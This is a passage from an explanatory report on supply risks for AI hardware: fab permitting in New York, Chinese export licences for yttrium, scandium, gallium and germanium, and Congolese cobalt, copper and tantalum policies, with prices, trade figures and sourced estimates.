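The exemption would probably not have spared Micron a federal review in New York. The company also needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands, and the Corps had begun the review before the Commerce Department took over in April 2024. Companies that build on industrial land without wetlands have more to gain from the exemption.

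In 2024 the government also reviewed upgrades to existing fabs as a group and found that they normally cause no significant environmental harm, according to the Federal Register. Subsidised upgrades within a fab's existing footprint therefore normally need no full impact statement. This could increase chip supply sooner than faster permits for new sites would, because an upgrade needs much less construction.

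The clearest reported saving comes from an older experiment in which Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, received a flexible air permit. The permit capped the fab's total emissions instead of requiring approval for each change, and Intel made 150–200 changes to its equipment and processes without new permits. VerWey reports that this saved hundreds of business days, and Intel said it might otherwise have moved the investment elsewhere. Total emissions remained capped, so the savings didn't depend on letting the factory pollute more.

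More recent reforms go further but have had little time to show results. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review must cover. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. He signed the permitting law only days ago, on 3 December 2026. Micron's 21-month review ended after the first two of these changes, but agencies had done most of the work by then, so its length isn't a good test of the reforms.

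### How Taiwan and Singapore prepare sites

Governments can also save time by preparing a site before a company needs it. When Micron was considering a fab in Taiwan, according to VerWey, officials helped it acquire land, sped up the paperwork, coordinated work on underground pipes and organised job fairs. Singapore has industrial estates where plots already have electricity and roads, and some have finished buildings.

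In Clay, by contrast, Micron's project requires a larger substation, a gas line, new water mains and an industrial wastewater plant, which several agencies and utilities have to approve and build. If New York had done this work in advance, less of it could have been on the project's critical path.

Water and other shared resources still need protection after a site has been prepared. Fabs use so much water that Taiwan's government had to take special measures during a record drought to keep its chipmakers supplied. A review that plans for drought can protect both the factory and its neighbours.

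Even a prepared site can lose a planned factory for other reasons. Officials in Marcy, New York, had spent years promoting a site of more than 400 acres (160 hectares) that already has one chip manufacturer. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to build a $45 billion plant there to make NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, PCs and data centres. Solidigm dropped the plan in December 2026.

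The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (2026) attributes the decision to a slowing NAND market and stalled talks over export licences. Solidigm had planned to pay for the plant with sales from its factory in Dalian, China, but Washington hadn't allowed it to send more American equipment there. WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026) reports that the county's executive, Anthony Picente, thinks the company couldn't get everything together in time. He is still trying to find another company to commit to the site before the federal tax credit expires at the end of the month.

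## Tracing rare earths, gallium and germanium into chipmaking

Solidigm was waiting for American export licences, but Chinese licences affect far more of the chip industry. China refines most of the world's rare earths, gallium and germanium, and its government decides which foreign buyers get them. The quantities are small, but a shortage of a few tonnes can matter if a machine can't run properly without them. The world used about 60 tonnes of scandium oxide in 2025, according to *Scandium*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (Johnston, 2026).

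### What each metal does

Yttrium has the most direct link to AI processors. An etching machine removes material from a wafer with plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. The plasma also wears away parts inside the machine, which over time shed tiny particles that can ruin a chip if they land on the wafer. Toolmakers slow this wear by coating some of the parts with yttrium oxide or another yttrium compound (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

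The coatings wear out too, so a fab needs a steady supply of them, although finished accelerators need none. Worn coatings shed particles, which ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In the earlier yield example, 70% of phone chips and 12% of the much larger AI chips worked. If extra particles raised the defect density by 10%, the fab would lose 3.5% of its working phone chips and 19% of its working AI chips. A mature line where 80% of the large chips work would lose only about 2% of them. A fab that ran short of coated parts could therefore lose yield before it had to stop any machines.

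Several companies handle the yttrium before it reaches a fab. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, planned to buy it in China, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell some of that back to China. Another Japanese company, AGC, uses yttrium to coat parts for chipmaking tools. One Chinese company starts from yttrium oxide that is 99.999% pure. New suppliers can't enter quickly because each customer has to test and approve their material.

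Scandium matters more for phones than for accelerators. Some of the filters that separate radio frequencies in phones and base stations use a thin vibrating film of aluminium scandium nitride. The Modern War Institute calls these films essential for 5G and estimates that China makes effectively all of the scandium metal for advanced semiconductor uses.

AI companies also depend on scandium indirectly, through the fuel cells that power some data centres. Bloom Energy, which sells these fuel cells, reportedly accounts for about 74% of world scandium consumption. Each 100 kilowatts of its fuel cells contain 13–15 kilograms of scandium oxide. A one-gigawatt data centre powered entirely by them would need 130–150 tonnes, well above the 80 tonnes the world produced in 2025. Bloom's chief executive, K.R. Sridhar, says the company buys scandium on several continents and doesn't depend on China. Data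 centres can also use other power sources.

Rare-earth magnets drive motors in chipmaking tools and move the arms of hard disk drives. They consist mainly of neodymium, praseodymium, iron and boron, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong at high temperatures. Finished magnets have become much easier to buy than the metals inside them. China's magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025 but recovered to 5,952 tonnes by December (Keen and Georges, 2026, *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*). A toolmaker may therefore have no trouble buying Chinese magnets while a Japanese magnet maker can't get the dysprosium to make its own.

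Gallium and germanium aren't rare earths, though news reports often group them with rare earths. Chipmakers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make compound semiconductors, which they use instead of silicon in many radio chips, power electronics and lasers. Wafers of these compounds account for about 79% of US gallium consumption, according to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Germanium is used in infrared lenses and in the glass of optical fibres, which carry data within and between data centres. USGS's *Germanium* (2026) ranks fibre optics as the largest US use of germanium. Some chips also contain a mixture of silicon and germanium.

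AI processors and their memory are mainly silicon, so a shortage of gallium or germanium would mostly affect the equipment around them. Such a shortage could still delay a data centre waiting for optical links or power supplies.

### Why separation is scarcer than ore

A mine produces many rare earths mixed together. Refiners usually dissolve the mixture in acid and stir it with an oily liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than another. Because the elements are so chemically similar, refiners have to repeat the process many times. If each step doubled the ratio of yttrium to one impurity, going from equal amounts to 99.999% purity would take 17 steps. A real plant needs many more, because it has to remove several impurities without losing too much yttrium.

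China's lead in rare earths is larger in separation than in mining. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Those figures don't include yttrium. The consultancy CRU, cited by 王, estimates that China has about 99% of separation capacity for the heavy rare earths, a group that usually includes yttrium.

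A company that wants to build its own rare-earth separation plant outside China also needs special equipment and experienced staff. Few other countries make the steel cells used for separation, and the IEA says buyers of rare-earth equipment often wait several years. China banned exports of its separation technology in December 2023.

Large yttrium deposits exist in many countries, but not every rare-earth mine contains much of it. At Mountain Pass in California, yttrium makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths in the ore, according to *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026). If all 51,000 tonnes of rare earths that the United States mined in 2025 had that composition, they would have contained about 60 tonnes of yttrium. The country used roughly 300 tonnes that year and 500 the year before, so even perfect separation at Mountain Pass would not have met demand.

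Nearly all commercial deposits of heavy rare earths are in southern China and Myanmar, according to Bedford (2025) in *Rare Earths and Industry*. Myanmar has long sent its ore to China for processing. Companies elsewhere therefore need both a suitable mine and a separation plant, though separation plants are still scarcer.

The world isn't short of yttrium. Johnston estimates that mines produced 10,000–15,000 tonnes in 2025, measured as oxide, and that China exported about 1,600 tonnes. Foreign buyers need only a small part of world output, but they can't easily get it from anywhere but China.

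Gallium is also concentrated in China, which made 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

### The controls and their dates

China has introduced its controls in stages and paused some of them, but the licensing rules for gallium, germanium, yttrium and scandium have stayed in force.

| Introduced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
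| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, scandium, dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, on processing equipment and on foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
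| January–February 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to military users in Japan, and restrictions on 40 Japanese organisations | In force |

The first pauses followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. China paused that month's new controls for a year and suspended the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. Exporters still needed licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

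China extended both pauses by two months shortly before they were due to end. On 9 November it announced that the October 2025 controls would stay on hold until 10 January, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. In VOA (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund describes this as a longer suspension of rules aimed at the United States, not an end to China's export controls.

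The first extension did not affect yttrium, because the pause had never covered the April 2025 licensing requirements. The US government had suggested otherwise in November 2025, when it said that China would issue general licences that would effectively end the April controls. By December China had issued such licences to selected exporters, but the controls remained.

To get a licence, exporters have to show that the metal is for civilian use, according to The Jakarta Post's *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026). For shipments to Japan, Chinese officials also ask who will buy the metal, what products it will go into and whether those products will go on to countries such as the United States (Kyodo's *China tightens screening of Japan-bound rare earth exports*). Some Chinese suppliers with licences still hesitate to ship because they fear the material could end up with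 a restricted user.

The rules are looser for some processed materials. 王 notes that qualifying spray powders for coatings can leave China without a licence. Toolmakers could avoid part of the shortage by buying finished powder from China instead of having Japanese companies make it from Chinese oxide. That would keep their machines running but move more of the supply chain to China.

The paused controls could do much more damage. The IEA estimates that they would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk if China enforced them in full. This figure is the value of the goods exposed to a shortage, so the expected losses are far lower.

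Even the possibility of new controls can raise prices. The European price of erbium, a rare earth used in fibre optics, rose about 50% between early June and early August 2026, as traders and users stocked up before the pause was due to end. The Financial Times reported this, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

### Shipments and prices since April 2025

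The licences sharply cut China's direct sales to the United States. China exported 333 tonnes of yttrium products there in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, a fall of 95%. Reuters reported these figures, from Chinese customs data, in a February 2026 story carried by The Telegraph India.

Shipments have been irregular since then. The United States received 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, about six weeks' supply at the earlier rate, apparently after the White House intervened for a large American company. The shipment shows how quickly Beijing can ease the shortage when it wants to. The United States received nothing in January, May or June, according to customs data in The Standard's *US, Japanese officials discussed China's yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It received 29 tonnes in July.

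Japan has lost even more of its supply. China sent it 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, according to 王, who gives no source for either total. Both totals are consistent with Chinese customs data for September, which show 4 tonnes, down from 51 a year earlier. In June, Bloomberg calculated that Japan had received only 1.13% of its 2025 volume, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

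Japan made up for some of this by buying elsewhere. Its imports from all countries fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes in nine months. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), citing Japan's finance ministry, gives a first-half total of 204 tonnes. Imports therefore averaged about 34 tonnes a month in the first half and 30 in the third quarter.

Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the mining company Aclara, thinks most of the yttrium now on sale outside China probably left the country before the controls. If he is right, Japan's other suppliers are mainly selling old stock that will eventually run out.

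China also had a political reason to restrict shipments to Japan, which collapsed after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. By contrast, China's exports of rare earths and related products to the Netherlands more than doubled. TrendForce cites speculation that China wants to protect its access to chipmaking equipment, which would make sense given the importance of ASML, the Dutch equipment maker.

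The shortage also shows in prices. In November 2026 a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China, a roughly 125-fold difference. Before the controls there was hardly any difference. Bloomberg reported these prices from the agency Argus, and Kern (2026) repeats them in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*.

The European price of yttrium oxide rose from about $6 a kilogram in January 2025 to $270 in November, according to Jacobs in *The world is running out of yttrium*, and then more than quadrupled over the following year. Chinese factories can still buy it for about $9, so the high price abroad comes mainly from the export controls, not production costs.

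The European figure is approximate because few companies are trading. Chi Hin Ling, Argus's head of metals pricing for Asia, told Bloomberg that a seller sometimes offers 100 tonnes that nobody knew about at $1 million a tonne.

Lifting an export ban doesn't necessarily restore supply. Foreign buyers pay about 12 times the Chinese price for gallium, even though China has suspended its ban on sales to the US for more than a year. The remaining licence requirements, and the fear that the ban will return, are probably enough to keep supply tight. Dysprosium costs about 20 times as much abroad as in China, and terbium eight times, according to the Bloomberg figures in UDN's report.

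### Warnings, denials and chip production

Two North American coating companies that buy yttrium told Reuters they had temporarily paused production, and one was turning away smaller and foreign customers. A third had run out of yttrium oxide and stopped selling products that contain it. In Japan, Mitsui Kinzoku had little coating material left to export by August 2026 and was considering closing the sales office it had opened in China in April.

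There is still no confirmed case of a chip factory stopping because it lacked yttrium or another of these metals. Reuters found in February that the shortages had not yet reduced chip production. In August the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported no production disruption at AGC and no major disruption at Japan's chip equipment makers. Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker, said in November that its production was unaffected for now.

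The controls may still be harmful even though they haven't caused a stoppage. In spring 2025 a shortage of magnets forced some carmakers to shut down temporarily. Large chip companies are further along the supply chain from the raw material and often hold stocks of parts, so a yttrium shortage takes longer to affect them.

Some people in the chip industry have been very worried, and in November 2025 an unnamed executive rated the shortage's severity nine out of ten. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected longer waits and higher costs even if no factory had to close. His forecast has been more accurate than the more dramatic ones, at least for coating materials.

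Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned in February that American chipmakers were running low on scandium and probably had only months of stock left. He also said there were no working sources outside China. That is too strong for scandium oxide, because Johnston finds that 89% of US imports from 2021 to 2024 came from Japan, which refines material from the Philippines. Patel may be closer to right about the refined metal used in radio filters. Two industry sources told Reuters that US chipmakers were waiting longer for Chinese scandium licences and had asked Washington for help.

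In October the Financial Times reported that Japan could run out of yttrium within months, quoting a Japanese official who called the situation serious and warned of a risk to the world economy. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied that supplies were about to run out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Japan keeps the size of its stocks secret. Japan was also asking Washington to put pressure on China, which gave officials a reason to emphasize the shortage, while the minister had to avoid setting off panic buying.

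China rejects the blame, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the controls were lawful and aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions, according to *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes analysts who point out that the reported shortage was a forecast and that Japan had not run out.

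China's statement in January that it expected no effect on "normal civilian trade" is hard to reconcile with the customs data. Mitsui Kinzoku makes materials for chip equipment. Proterial, which supplies carmakers, received no new licences for its magnet materials between November 2025 and July 2026. The data can't show how much of the fall in exports came from refused licences and how much from exporters who were afraid to ship.

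Company filings in Japan are also easy to misread. Reuters counted nearly 200 filings in May and June 2026 that mentioned rare earths. In more than two-thirds of them, companies said that export controls were hurting their business or could do so later. That share includes both companies with a real shortage and those that only see a risk. The watchmaker Citizen warned that long restrictions could affect it, then told Reuters that the restrictions hadn't affected its production or earnings (The Spokesman-Review's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*).

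### New supply outside China

Several companies plan to produce yttrium outside China, but little of it is likely to reach customers before 2028. The table lists samples and raw material separately from planned commercial production.

| Project | What it has produced or plans to produce | Date and quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated yttrium | Planned for 2028, no tonnage given |
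| Solvay, France | Separated rare earths from Brazilian material that contains yttrium | First raw material due in 2028 |
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | Yttrium oxide samples from a demonstration plant | First delivery in November 2026 |
| USA Rare Earth, Brazil | Mixed rare earths, with the yttrium not yet separated | Commercial shipments under way, target of about 6,400 tonnes a year for all rare earths |
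| ReElement, Indiana | Yttrium oxide | Planned 200 tonnes a year from December 2025 and 400 from March 2026 |
| IonicRE and USSM, Missouri | Recycled rare earths, with yttrium as a by-product | In the design stage |

Lynas has the strongest record. In May 2025 it became the first company outside China to produce separated heavy rare-earth oxides, according to finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The president of Sojitz, its Japanese partner, expects supplies of medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, to grow from the second half of 2027 at the earliest, while Lynas gives 2028 as its date for yttrium.

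USA Rare Earth's delivery in November consists of samples for the customer's early tests. The company must then adjust its process and get the product approved before it can supply commercial volumes. Its Brazilian mine already ships in commercial volumes, but someone still has to separate the yttrium. SMM's *Prices outside China remained stable this week* gives the 6,400-tonne target, which covers all the rare earths in the ore and so is a poor guide to how much yttrium will be available.

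ReElement's plan would have covered most of American demand for yttrium, which Jacobs puts at 470 tonnes a year. But North American buyers were paying about $1,650 a kilogram in mid-November 2026, and the price would probably be much lower if 400 tonnes a year were reaching them. In February the US Geological Survey still knew of no fully commercial plant in the country that could separate or refine yttrium.

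The TSMC fabs due to start production in 2027 will need coated tools before most of this supply arrives, and existing fabs will keep wearing out their coatings. Chipmakers outside China will therefore depend mainly on Chinese licences, stockpiles and powders that need no licence until 2028. The consultancy Project Blue expects very limited supply outside China for another year or two.

Rio Tinto's plant at Sorel-Tracy in Quebec is expanding to produce 9 tonnes of scandium oxide a year, more than the United States imported directly in any year from 2021 to 2025. A planned mine and processing plant in Nebraska is projected to produce 104 tonnes a year, more than current world output. Makers of radio chips would also need companies outside China to turn the oxide into sufficiently pure metal, and the United States has only small refineries for this.

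High prices haven't been enough to get yttrium plants built quickly, partly because nobody knows how long those prices will last. A plant selling 400 tonnes a year would earn about $460 million at the European price but less than $4 million at the Chinese one. If Beijing let exports resume, a new plant could lose almost all its revenue before it repaid its loans.

Long contracts with minimum prices can reduce that risk. USA Rare Earth has signed one, backed by the US government, that guarantees prices for 15 years for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium from its Brazilian mine. It has no such guarantee for yttrium.

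## Tracing copper, cobalt and tantalum from the Democratic Republic of the Congo

China's export licences let Beijing choose who gets its rare earths, whereas the DRC restricts cobalt exports to raise the price for every buyer. On 30 November 2026 it suspended all cobalt exports until further notice, according to the Associated Press's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). The country also supplies copper, tantalum and a little germanium, none of which the suspension covers.

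### Which metals AI would miss most

The table ranks the four metals by how much AI would suffer if the Congolese supply disappeared.

| Rank | Metal | DRC's share in 2025 | Route to the buyer | Use in AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copper | 14% of mine output | Mostly leaves as refined metal | Power equipment, grids, chip wiring |
| 2 | Tantalum | 52% of mine output | Ore, much of it smuggled through Rwanda, goes to smelters, many of them in China | Capacitors, barrier films in chips |
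| 3 | Cobalt | 73% of mine output | Trucks carry cobalt hydroxide to ports such as Durban, and ships take it to Chinese refiners | Some backup batteries, some chip wiring |
| 4 | Germanium | About 2% of demand | A plant in Lubumbashi sends concentrate to Belgium | Optical fibre, some chips |

Copper ranks first because of the power supply. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, estimates that the DRC mined 3.2 million of the world's 23 million tonnes in 2025, second only to Chile. Chips contain very little of it. If the copper on each wafer formed a solid film 5 micrometres thick, it would weigh about 3 grams, and a fab processing 100,000 wafers a month would deposit less than 4 tonnes a year.

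Transformers, cables and power lines need far more copper. If a data centre and its grid connection take 30 tonnes per megawatt, ten new gigawatts would take 300,000 tonnes, about a tenth of what the DRC mines in a year. AI companies could probably outbid other buyers for that amount, but a loss of 14% of world supply would make grid equipment more expensive for everyone. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables and some electrical equipment, which would limit the price increase.

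Tantalum would rank first of the three minerals if we counted only the parts inside a server. The DRC mined 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes in 2025, and Rwanda mined another 400, according to *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026). Its best-known use in AI hardware is in capacitors, which steady the flow of electricity in a circuit. The boards for Nvidia's H100 cards use as many as 25 tantalum capacitors, a former executive of the capacitor maker Yageo told Argus (*Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply*, 2026).

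The accelerators themselves need only a small share of the world's tantalum. Nvidia is expected to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each chip needed 25 capacitors, each containing 0.1 grams of tantalum, the total would be about 15 tonnes, or 0.6% of mine output. This estimate excludes the rest of the data centre, and Argus describes data centres as a major driver of tantalum demand. Friedline lists aluminium, ceramics and niobium as more expensive or lower-performing substitutes for tantalum in capacitors, but names none for the barrier films in chips.

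AI depends much less on cobalt, even though the DRC dominates its supply. Data centres need backup batteries to keep servers running until the generators start, but they can use types that contain no cobalt. Batteries based on iron and phosphorus already have a significant share of the Chinese market, according to the USGS. Chip wiring uses very little cobalt.

The DRC has produced little germanium so far. A subsidiary of Gécamines, the state mining company, recovers it in Lubumbashi from slag, the waste of old smelters. Umicore, a Belgian refiner, processes the concentrate for uses that include solar cells.

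The plant can make about 30 tonnes a year but produced only four or five in 2025, according to Semafor's *Belgium backs major germanium plant in DR Congo*. At full capacity it could supply up to 15% of world demand. That supply would matter more because China, which makes about 60% of the world's germanium, restricts exports. Belgium has approved a state guarantee so that Umicore can pay for deliveries in advance, but the terms are still being negotiated.

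### Why cobalt output follows the price of copper

In 2025 the DRC mined about 14 tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt. At early August's copper price of $14,300 a tonne, 14 tonnes were worth about $200,000. A tonne of cobalt was worth $33,000 in late November, according to Africanews' *DR Congo halts cobalt exports again amid drop in prices* (2026). Doubling the cobalt price would raise the combined value by only 14%, while a 50% rise in the copper price would raise it by 43%.

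The owners of a Congolese mine that has paid for itself with copper therefore have little reason to close it when cobalt is cheap. Congolese cobalt output rose from 226,000 tonnes in 2024 to 230,000 in 2025, even though the price fell to a nine-year low and the government banned exports for much of the year. Because cobalt is a by-product, a high cobalt price alone also does little to get new copper mines built.

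Congolese miners use acid to dissolve both copper and cobalt out of the ore, so a problem with copper processing can also reduce cobalt output. They had trouble getting chemicals after the US-Israeli war on Iran disrupted shipments. Imports of sulphuric acid fell from 113,000 tonnes in the first quarter of 2025 to 29,200 a year later, according to shipping data in Reuters' *Democratic Republic of Congo Copper Exports Fall 15%, Cobalt Rebounds* (2026).

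Copper exports fell by 14.6% over the same period, although they had been unusually high the year before. The shipping data show much larger copper tonnages than the official figures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amounts.

### From a ban to quotas and back

Large mine expansions, especially by the Chinese company CMOC, had produced too much cobalt by early 2025, and the price fell below $10 a pound ($22,000 a tonne). The Congolese government has intervened repeatedly since then.

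| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ban on all cobalt exports |
| October 2025 | Quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of the year and 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027 |
| November 2025 | Exporters must pay a 10% royalty in advance and get a certificate of compliance |
| June 2026 | Miners lose any quota they have not used by 30 June |
| 30 November 2026 | Second suspension of all exports, with a review after four months |

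Miners get 87,000 of the 96,600 tonnes, divided in proportion to their past exports, according to Investing News Network (2026). The other 9,600 go to a state reserve, which also receives the forfeited quotas. The regulator, ARECOMS, said it would use the forfeited volumes to fund processing plants in the country, Investing News Network (2026) reported in June.

Cobalt exports recovered slowly after the first ban. NS Energy (2025) reported that none had left by late November 2025, because companies were still trying to understand the new paperwork. The government later let miners use their first-quarter quotas until the end of June. Miners rushed to meet the deadline, and almost half of the second quarter's exports left in June, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026).

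The restrictions at first raised cobalt prices sharply. Cobalt metal rose from about $21,000 a tonne in early 2025 to $56,414 at the start of 2026. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the powder that makes up most of the DRC's cobalt exports, more than quadrupled but then fell by almost half from its April peak, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

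The new suspension pushed cobalt prices up again before it began. Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026) reports that cobalt rose from $33,080 to $43,855 within days of the announcement on 23 November. The suspension also stops shipments that the regulator had already approved but that had not left the country by 30 November. Exports won't resume automatically after the four-month review, because the regulator has to make a separate decision.

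The price of cobalt rose after the quotas, and the mines minister, Louis Watum, defends the policy by saying the quotas "catapulted" it. He promises to continue the suspension for as long as the government considers it necessary. ARECOMS blames the later fall in price on weak demand, growing stocks and speculation. The government also wants more processing jobs at home and more control over illegal exports.

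The DRC may not earn more from cobalt when the price rises, because it now exports much less. It exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. Cobalt metal averaged about $26,000 a tonne in 2024, so to earn as much in 2026 the DRC would have needed a price about 2.4 times as high, or about $62,000, which is above even the January 2026 price.

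The actual result was probably better than this, because hydroxide prices rose more steeply than metal prices and the mines still have the unsold cobalt. Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) cites S&P Global modelling in which quotas raise the value of exports in 2027 to about 24% above its 2024 level. The modelling predates the new suspension.

### A shortage abroad and a glut at home

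In 2025 the DRC mined 230,000 tonnes of cobalt and exported only 44,500, so about 185,000 tonnes stayed in the country. This is consistent with an estimate by the consultancy CRU, reported by MiningMX (2026), that Congolese miners have stockpiled more than 200,000 tonnes since 2024, over twice the annual export quota.

The two largest exporters reacted in opposite ways. Glencore, a Swiss company, had an export quota of 22,800 tonnes for 2026 and enough finished cobalt to fill it for a while, so it concentrated on copper. It left more of its cobalt dissolved in its processing plants, which saves the cost of finishing a product it can't sell yet. Its cobalt output fell 52% to 13,700 tonnes in the first nine months.

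CMOC planned to keep producing cobalt at full speed in 2026, up to 120,000 tonnes against an export quota of 31,200. The company justifies this by saying that its ore is rich and the cobalt costs little extra to produce. If it produces 120,000 tonnes, it will add about 89,000 to its stocks in one year. Only a company with plenty of money can afford to wait to sell that much, so smaller miners may have to sell to larger ones. CMOC is also counting on the government to eventually let it export the metal on reasonable terms. ARECOMS has reserved the right to buy excess stocks but hasn't made the price clear.

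Investing News Network's *Cobalt Market Forecast* (2026) reports two estimates of the 2027 cobalt shortage by Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a research firm. The shortage would be 40,000 tonnes if all cobalt produced counts as supply, and 127,000 tonnes if cobalt that can't leave the DRC is excluded. The difference, about two-thirds of the larger estimate, is cobalt that miners will have produced but can't ship.

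Government policy thus caused the shortage abroad during a glut. New mines elsewhere would take years to build, while the DRC already has plenty of cobalt above ground. If Kinshasa lifted the restrictions, the first cargoes could reach China in two to three months, by road to Durban and then by sea. The whole stock would take longer, since shipping 200,000 tonnes at the 2024 rate of about 16,000 tonnes a month would take about a year.

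Foreign refiners also coped better than the DRC expected. Benchmark's analysts say Chinese companies used a nickel-cobalt product from Indonesia, recycled batteries and cobalt metal from their own stocks. Many traders had underestimated those stocks.

The second suspension could be harder to absorb because the refiners have already used some of their reserves. Benchmark expects it to remove 29,000 tonnes from the market, equal to four months of the miners' quota. Indonesia mined 44,000 tonnes in 2025 and could supply about 55,000 in 2027, which isn't enough to replace the DRC's supply.

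### Why most copper escapes the concentrate ban

Separately, the DRC banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are crushed ore with much of the waste rock removed. Three ministers signed the order on 29 June 2026, and it became public in August. The benchmark copper price then rose by up to 1.8%, according to Reuters' *Congo bans copper and cobalt concentrates exports, official order says* (2026).

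The ban affects little of the country's copper because miners already refine most of it before export. In the first quarter of 2026 the DRC exported 696,725 tonnes of cathodes, which are plates of refined copper, and 53,926 tonnes of concentrate containing 18,863 tonnes of copper. Cathodes therefore accounted for 97% of the copper in these two products.

Losing Congolese concentrate will also have little effect on Chinese smelters. The DRC supplied only 1.9% of China's copper concentrate imports in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global. Cobalt mostly leaves the DRC as hydroxide, which has already been chemically processed, so the quotas and the new suspension matter far more for cobalt.

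The government wants companies to do more of the valuable processing in the country. It banned concentrate exports before, in 2013, 2019 and 2023, but granted exceptions when the country had too few smelters. The new order again allows one-year exceptions. If miners produce more concentrate than local smelters can take, the government will have to grant more exceptions or accept lower exports.

### Tantalum from the Rubaya mines

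Tantalum comes from coltan, an ore that miners dig around Rubaya in the eastern province of North Kivu, far from the copper belt in the south. The M23, a rebel group that UN experts say Rwanda supports, seized the area on 30 April 2024. Rwanda denies supporting the group.

Reports often credit Rubaya with about 15% of the world's tantalum. Shanghai Metals Market's *Rubaya* shows one way to arrive at this figure. UN experts estimated that traders moved about 120 tonnes of coltan a month between May and October 2024, a rate of 1,440 tonnes a year. If the concentrate contained 32% tantalum oxide, it would hold about 377 tonnes of tantalum, or 15% of the 2,500 tonnes mined worldwide in 2025.

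Rubaya is clearly a major source, but the 15% is only a rough estimate. Nobody has confirmed the 32% or shown that the flow stayed the same all year. The UN experts found in 2026 that production had grown, so the share could now be higher.

#### From the mine to the smelter

Much of the ore crosses into Rwanda, where traders mix it with local ore and sell it as Rwandan, according to Argus (2026). The campaign group Global Witness traced more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan (allAfrica, *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?*, 2026). It later reported that at least five of Rwanda's seven biggest coltan exporters had bought ore from Rubaya (allAfrica, *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm*, 2026). Intermediaries then sell the ore to smelters, and Global Witness thinks it probably ends up in the products of major technology companies.

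Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China imported 2,865 tonnes of tantalum ore from Rwanda in 2025, up 82% from 2023. If this ore contained 32% tantalum oxide, it held about 750 tonnes of tantalum, but USGS estimates that Rwanda mined only 400 tonnes. Some of the difference could come from the assumed ore grade or from legal transit trade, but Rwandan mines probably could not have produced all of the ore.

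#### Why tagging failed

Buyers once relied on tags to prove where ore came from. ITSCI, an industry programme for tracing minerals, suspended tagging in the territory around Rubaya eight days after the M23 takeover. Even before the suspension, ore from a mine that had lost its permit could be sold with a neighbouring mine's papers. Global Witness argues that ITSCI and similar schemes have failed to keep conflict minerals out of the supply chain.

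US law requires listed companies to investigate whether their tantalum may have financed armed groups in the DRC or neighbouring countries. Global Witness considers the rule too weak because it has brought little accountability further down the supply chain. Checks become even harder once a smelter has mixed ore from many sources, so buyers need to know the exact mine before smelting.

#### Accidents and prices

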